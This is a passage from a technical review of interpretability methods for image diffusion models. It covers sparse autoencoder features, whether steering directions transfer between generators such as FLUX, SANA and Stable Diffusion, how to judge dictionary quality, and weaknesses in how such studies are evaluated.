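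Users may also have to apply a feature differently. SDXL normally uses guidance, so the feature needs opposite signs in the prompted and unprompted runs, as described earlier. Running for more steps also lets the user choose when to intervene, and starting later kept more of the original picture.

Xu and colleagues tested reuse on their 1,000 edits by steering SANA with dictionaries from SANA-Sprint, its faster descendant. They kept the same features for each edit. With all 15 dictionaries, the features still moved the object towards the description on average, but the rest of the picture changed about 50% more than in SANA-Sprint.

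SANA seems harder to edit locally with any push of this kind, so reusing the features probably didn't cause the larger changes to the rest of the picture. The dense direction also changed the rest of the picture more in SANA than in SANA-Sprint, by 49%, even though the researchers computed it afresh in SANA. Its gain on the object was 10% smaller in SANA, while the average gain from the reused features was only 7% smaller. A dictionary trained on SANA itself would show whether reuse makes the edits worse, but Xu and colleagues did not train one.

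All these pairs are an easy test of whether controls carry over. Developers made SDXL Turbo and SANA-Sprint by training each to reproduce what a slower model does, so the two models in each pair probably share much of their internal structure. Reuse between unrelated models may not be possible. A feature from SDXL Turbo is a list of 1,280 numbers and one from FLUX is a list of 3,072, so they can't be added together.

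### Translating a direction between models

Researchers can address this mismatch by training a small network, called a mapper, to translate one model's activations into another's. Prakash and colleagues included this option in their DreamReader toolkit and tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version of that model customised with a LoRA. They recorded activations from the middle of both U-Nets and trained the mapper to predict the original model's activations from those of the customised one.

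Next, they took a steering direction from the customised model, using as few as two prompts, such as "a photo of a Black man" and "a photo of a man". They translated this direction with the mapper and added the result to the original model during generation.

Translating a direction is simple if the mapper is linear. If it turns an activation $h$ into $Ah+b$, then adding a direction $v$ to $h$ always shifts the result by

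$$\big(A(h+v)+b\big)-\big(Ah+b\big)=Av.$$

The mapper in this test was an MLP, which is nonlinear, so the shift can depend on the starting activation. A direction may therefore translate well for one picture but badly for another.

The evidence is two pairs of pictures, one steered towards a Black man and the other towards a sad child. Prakash and colleagues give no success rate. They also don't compare the translated direction with one taken from the original model using the same two prompts, or with the untranslated direction, which might work almost as well because the two models are so similar. The examples show that the procedure can run, but not that the mapper is useful. They plan to support FLUX-style models in future work.

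### Repeating the method on other models

Mazur and colleagues repeated two of their FLUX.1-schnell analyses on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained 32 new transcoders for each model and searched for the features again, so this tests whether the method, rather than the original units, carries over to other models.

One analysis compared the shift from text to image during generation in three models. At the last of four matched noise levels, the text stream supplied about 5% of the attribution in FLUX.1-schnell, 6% in FLUX.1-dev and 36% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In FLUX.1-schnell, changing text features late had no effect on whether a cat appeared. The same may not be true of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the text still matters near the end, but the researchers did not test late interventions on it.

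The other analysis examined the colour repair, which suppresses a "red" feature and three other features so that, for example, a stop sign can be white. The researchers used the same eight prompts, 30 seeds and strength of −80. The table covers only images in which the object was red before the intervention. Each cell gives the percentage of these images in which the object took on the requested colour, followed by the percentage in which it was destroyed.

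| Companions | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 17.1 / 82.0 | 22.9 / 77.1 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| Most often active together with "red" | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| From the attribution graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

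The evidence for the graph is stronger on the new models than on the original, FLUX.1-schnell, where its lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant. The lead was 19 points on FLUX.1-dev and 24 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Even so, a repair that destroys a third of the objects has little practical use. Almost nothing stayed red in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with either the graph or co-activation, so the remaining difficulty is keeping the object. The dictionaries may be part of the problem. Depending on the layer, they had 867 to 2,986 image features active at each position, compared with 137 to 584 in FLUX.1-dev, because the researchers did not adjust the training penalty for Stable Diffusion's smaller activations. Features from a sparser dictionary might be more specific and do less damage.

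A method that works in one model can fail in another with the same architecture. Choosing companions by their activity on the prompt's words destroyed no objects in FLUX.1-schnell but 42% of them in FLUX.1-dev. The figures also rest on few prompts. Only five of the eight produced red objects in FLUX.1-dev and six did in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so one difficult object, like the blue strawberry, can shift the average a lot. Mazur and colleagues ran their other experiments, including those on bats, layout, reflections and counting, only on FLUX.1-schnell.

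Style suppression was also weaker when researchers tried it on other models. SAeUron removed styles in 96.8% of cases from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on those styles. Xu and colleagues adapted the method to SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, changing one feature per style in their general-purpose dictionaries. Among the dictionaries that kept at least 90% of other styles and objects recognisable, the best one suppressed the target style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint images and 44.0% of Nitro-1-PixArt images.

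Using the feature for a different style gave only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the chosen features have a specific effect. The dictionaries, styles and tuning all differed, and any of these could have contributed to the drop from 96.8%. Results for individual styles didn't carry over between models either. The method suppressed mosaics well but hardly affected neon lines in SANA-Sprint, and did the reverse in Nitro-1-PixArt.

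### Accurate copying with few features

Repeating a method on a new model requires a good dictionary for that model. Xu and colleagues studied what makes a dictionary good by training 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, across two generators, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input.

The usual measure of quality is explained variance,

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x-\hat x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)},$$

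where $x$ is the activation and $\hat x$ is the SAE's copy. A perfect copy scores 1. One SAE, trained on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, scored 0.9997. Yet only 1.5% of its features, fewer than 300, were active at all during the last 256,000 training examples. The researchers also sampled 184 of its features and found just one that was active in at least 64 of 1,000 images, the minimum they required for judging what a feature responds to.

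A few channels with very large values could produce this result. If one channel accounts for 99.99% of the variance, an SAE that copies only that channel scores 0.9999 and learns nothing about the rest. Xu and colleagues don't establish that this happened, but diffusion transformers do have channels with very large values.

Relying on explained variance can also lead someone to choose the wrong layer. In all 30 matched comparisons, SAEs reconstructed the early layer's activations more accurately than the late layer's, but they used a smaller share of their features on the early layer. Choosing the layer with the higher explained variance would therefore leave fewer features to search.

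The SAE adds a constant vector to every copy. Starting training with that vector set to the average activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use in every comparison. For two of the three SAE types, it also multiplied the number of searchable features by 1.8 to 4.4 and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. The third type, TopK, already had plenty of searchable features, and adding more did not reliably improve its steering.

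A dictionary with more features doesn't necessarily give better control. In Nitro-1-PixArt, one dictionary with 1,583 searchable features achieved an average gain of 22.6 on the steering test, while another with 18,189 achieved 18.5. The only dependable way to judge how well a dictionary steers is to test it directly.

### Would retraining find the same features?

If two training runs produce different features, then a feature in one run's dictionary, such as number 4867, which detects nudity, may have no exact counterpart in the other's. A feature's absence from one dictionary would also be weak evidence that the generator lacks the concept, since another run might find the feature.

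Xu and colleagues trained each SAE only once, so their comparison can't show whether a second training run would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whom they cite, found that SAEs trained on the same data from language models learn different features when the random starting point changes. Someone could test this in an image generator by training an SAE twice from different starting points, pairing each feature with its nearest match in the other SAE, and checking whether the paired features change pictures in the same way.

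Results from Xu and colleagues offer some indirect reassurance, because their method doesn't depend on one particular dictionary. They steered each generator with 15 dictionaries, trained with different methods, and a text search found useful features in all of them. The choice of dictionary does affect how well steering works. Average gains with the contrastive search ranged from 25.6 to 33.4 in SANA-Sprint and from 16.2 to 22.6 in Nitro-1-PixArt.

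### When people and models judge differently

Many success rates in this field come from another model judging the picture. To check how reliable these judgements are, Mazur and colleagues had a vision-language model relabel all ten of their blind experiments, using the same question and pictures that the human annotators received. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, so the researchers could also measure how often people agreed with one another.

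| Experiment | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement between the model and an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a cat early or late | 90% | 93% |
| Turning a dog into a cat | 85% | 87% |
| Two meanings of "bat" | 87% | 83% |
| Moving an object left or right | 74% | 72% |
| Suppressing baseball-bat features | 79% | 49% |

The model did about as well as another person on four of the five tests. The exception was the baseball-bat test. Of the 114 objects that people no longer recognised as bats, the model labelled 53 as clear bats, which accounts for the gap between 87.5% and 37.5%.

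The other five experiments had one annotator each. Agreement between the annotator and the model was at least 81% for colour, colour leakage and negation. It was 72% for counting, although the two counts differed by at most one object in 96% of images, and lowest for reflections, at 63%. By the annotator's labels, suppressing the layer-11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images; by the model's labels, it did so in only 16. Using the model's labels, the claim that suppressing this feature leaves the water or mirror intact would be based on 11 of 16 images instead of 38 of 44.

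In every comparison, the same intervention did better under both kinds of judge. These experiments are therefore more reliable for showing which intervention works better than for showing how often it works.

This matters for the colour repair on the two new models, because only the vision-language model judged those images. On FLUX.1-schnell, it detected 236 of the 268 destroyed objects the annotator found in the tests with companions. It was more lenient than the annotator about partly recoloured objects, and accepted the colour in 54% of unmodified images, compared with the annotator's 36%. The graph's lead on the new models is probably too large for such errors to explain. But Mazur and colleagues did not check the judge against people on images from those models, and a judge's accuracy can vary between generators.

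Xu and colleagues found that the UnlearnCanvas style classifier was right only 9.9% of the time on ordinary images from SANA-Sprint and 9.5% on those from Nitro-1-PixArt. Because the benchmark counts an unrecognised style as removed, about 90% of these untouched images would have counted as successful removals.

Researchers trained a new classifier for each generator, which raised accuracy to 77.5% and 66.7%. When they swapped the two classifiers, accuracy was only 51% to 53%. They then limited the test to ten styles that the matching classifiers recognised reliably. Anyone who repeats a removal test on a new generator would first need to check that the classifier is reliable on that generator's unmodified images.

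### Choosing the best of ten strengths

In D-Scope's steering test, Xu and colleagues kept the best of ten strengths for each picture, which raises the average score even when a direction does nothing useful. If the ten scores were independent and scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 10, the highest would be about 15 on average. Neighbouring strengths give similar pictures, so the scores aren't independent and the real increase is smaller.

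A positive gain is therefore weak evidence by itself. The contrastive search's lead over the direct search is more reliable, because both searches had the same number of attempts.

Mazur and colleagues mostly used one or two fixed strengths. This avoids the inflation but can be unfair to a method that needs a different strength. Instead of choosing a single strength, RIEBench compares methods when they change the picture by the same amount. To predict what a user would get, researchers could choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure success on another.

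### Selected examples and missing baselines

The success rates also depend on which cases researchers choose to study. In an exploratory search, Mazur and colleagues built about 150 attribution graphs and kept those that suggested an idea they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked. Their results therefore include failures such as the square-wheeled bicycle, but leave out graphs that suggested nothing to test. This means the success rates don't apply to newly found faults. If, for example, one fault in five gave a useful graph and 80% of the resulting repairs worked, the method would repair 16% of faults.

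A simpler method might do as well as unit controls. Xu and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which steering language models with SAEs did worse than prompting and other simple methods. Image studies often include a simple method for comparison, and it tends to do well, as dense steering did in RIEBench and a new prompt did in D-Scope's test.

The colour repair has no such comparison. A user who gets a red stop sign would probably reword the prompt or try another seed before changing any features. Mazur and colleagues did not test rewording, but the published figures allow a rough estimate for seeds. On the three original prompts, the unmodified FLUX.1-schnell produced the requested colour 16.7% of the time, so five attempts would include a success at most about 60% of the time (1 − 0.833⁵). Changing the graph's features succeeded with 26 to 30 of 30 seeds, which is clearly better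 for these prompts. Another prompt in the test already succeeded 83.3% of the time without the repair, so two attempts would usually be enough.

### Which generators the tests cover

The transfer tests cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, SDXL and SDXL Turbo, two versions of FLUX.1, SANA and SANA-Sprint, and Nitro-1-PixArt. All are diffusion models whose weights anyone can download.

The four studies don't test these controls in autoregressive generators, which produce a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before, or in models that produce both text and images with a single network. Researchers could train an SAE on an autoregressive generator's activations in much the same way, but there would be no denoising steps, so findings about when to intervene would not apply directly.

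Outsiders normally can't use unit controls on closed commercial systems. Reading or changing a unit requires the model's activations, and a company that offers its generator only through a website or a programming interface normally doesn't provide them. Outsiders can measure how often such a system draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one, but only the company could look for the features responsible and try to suppress them.
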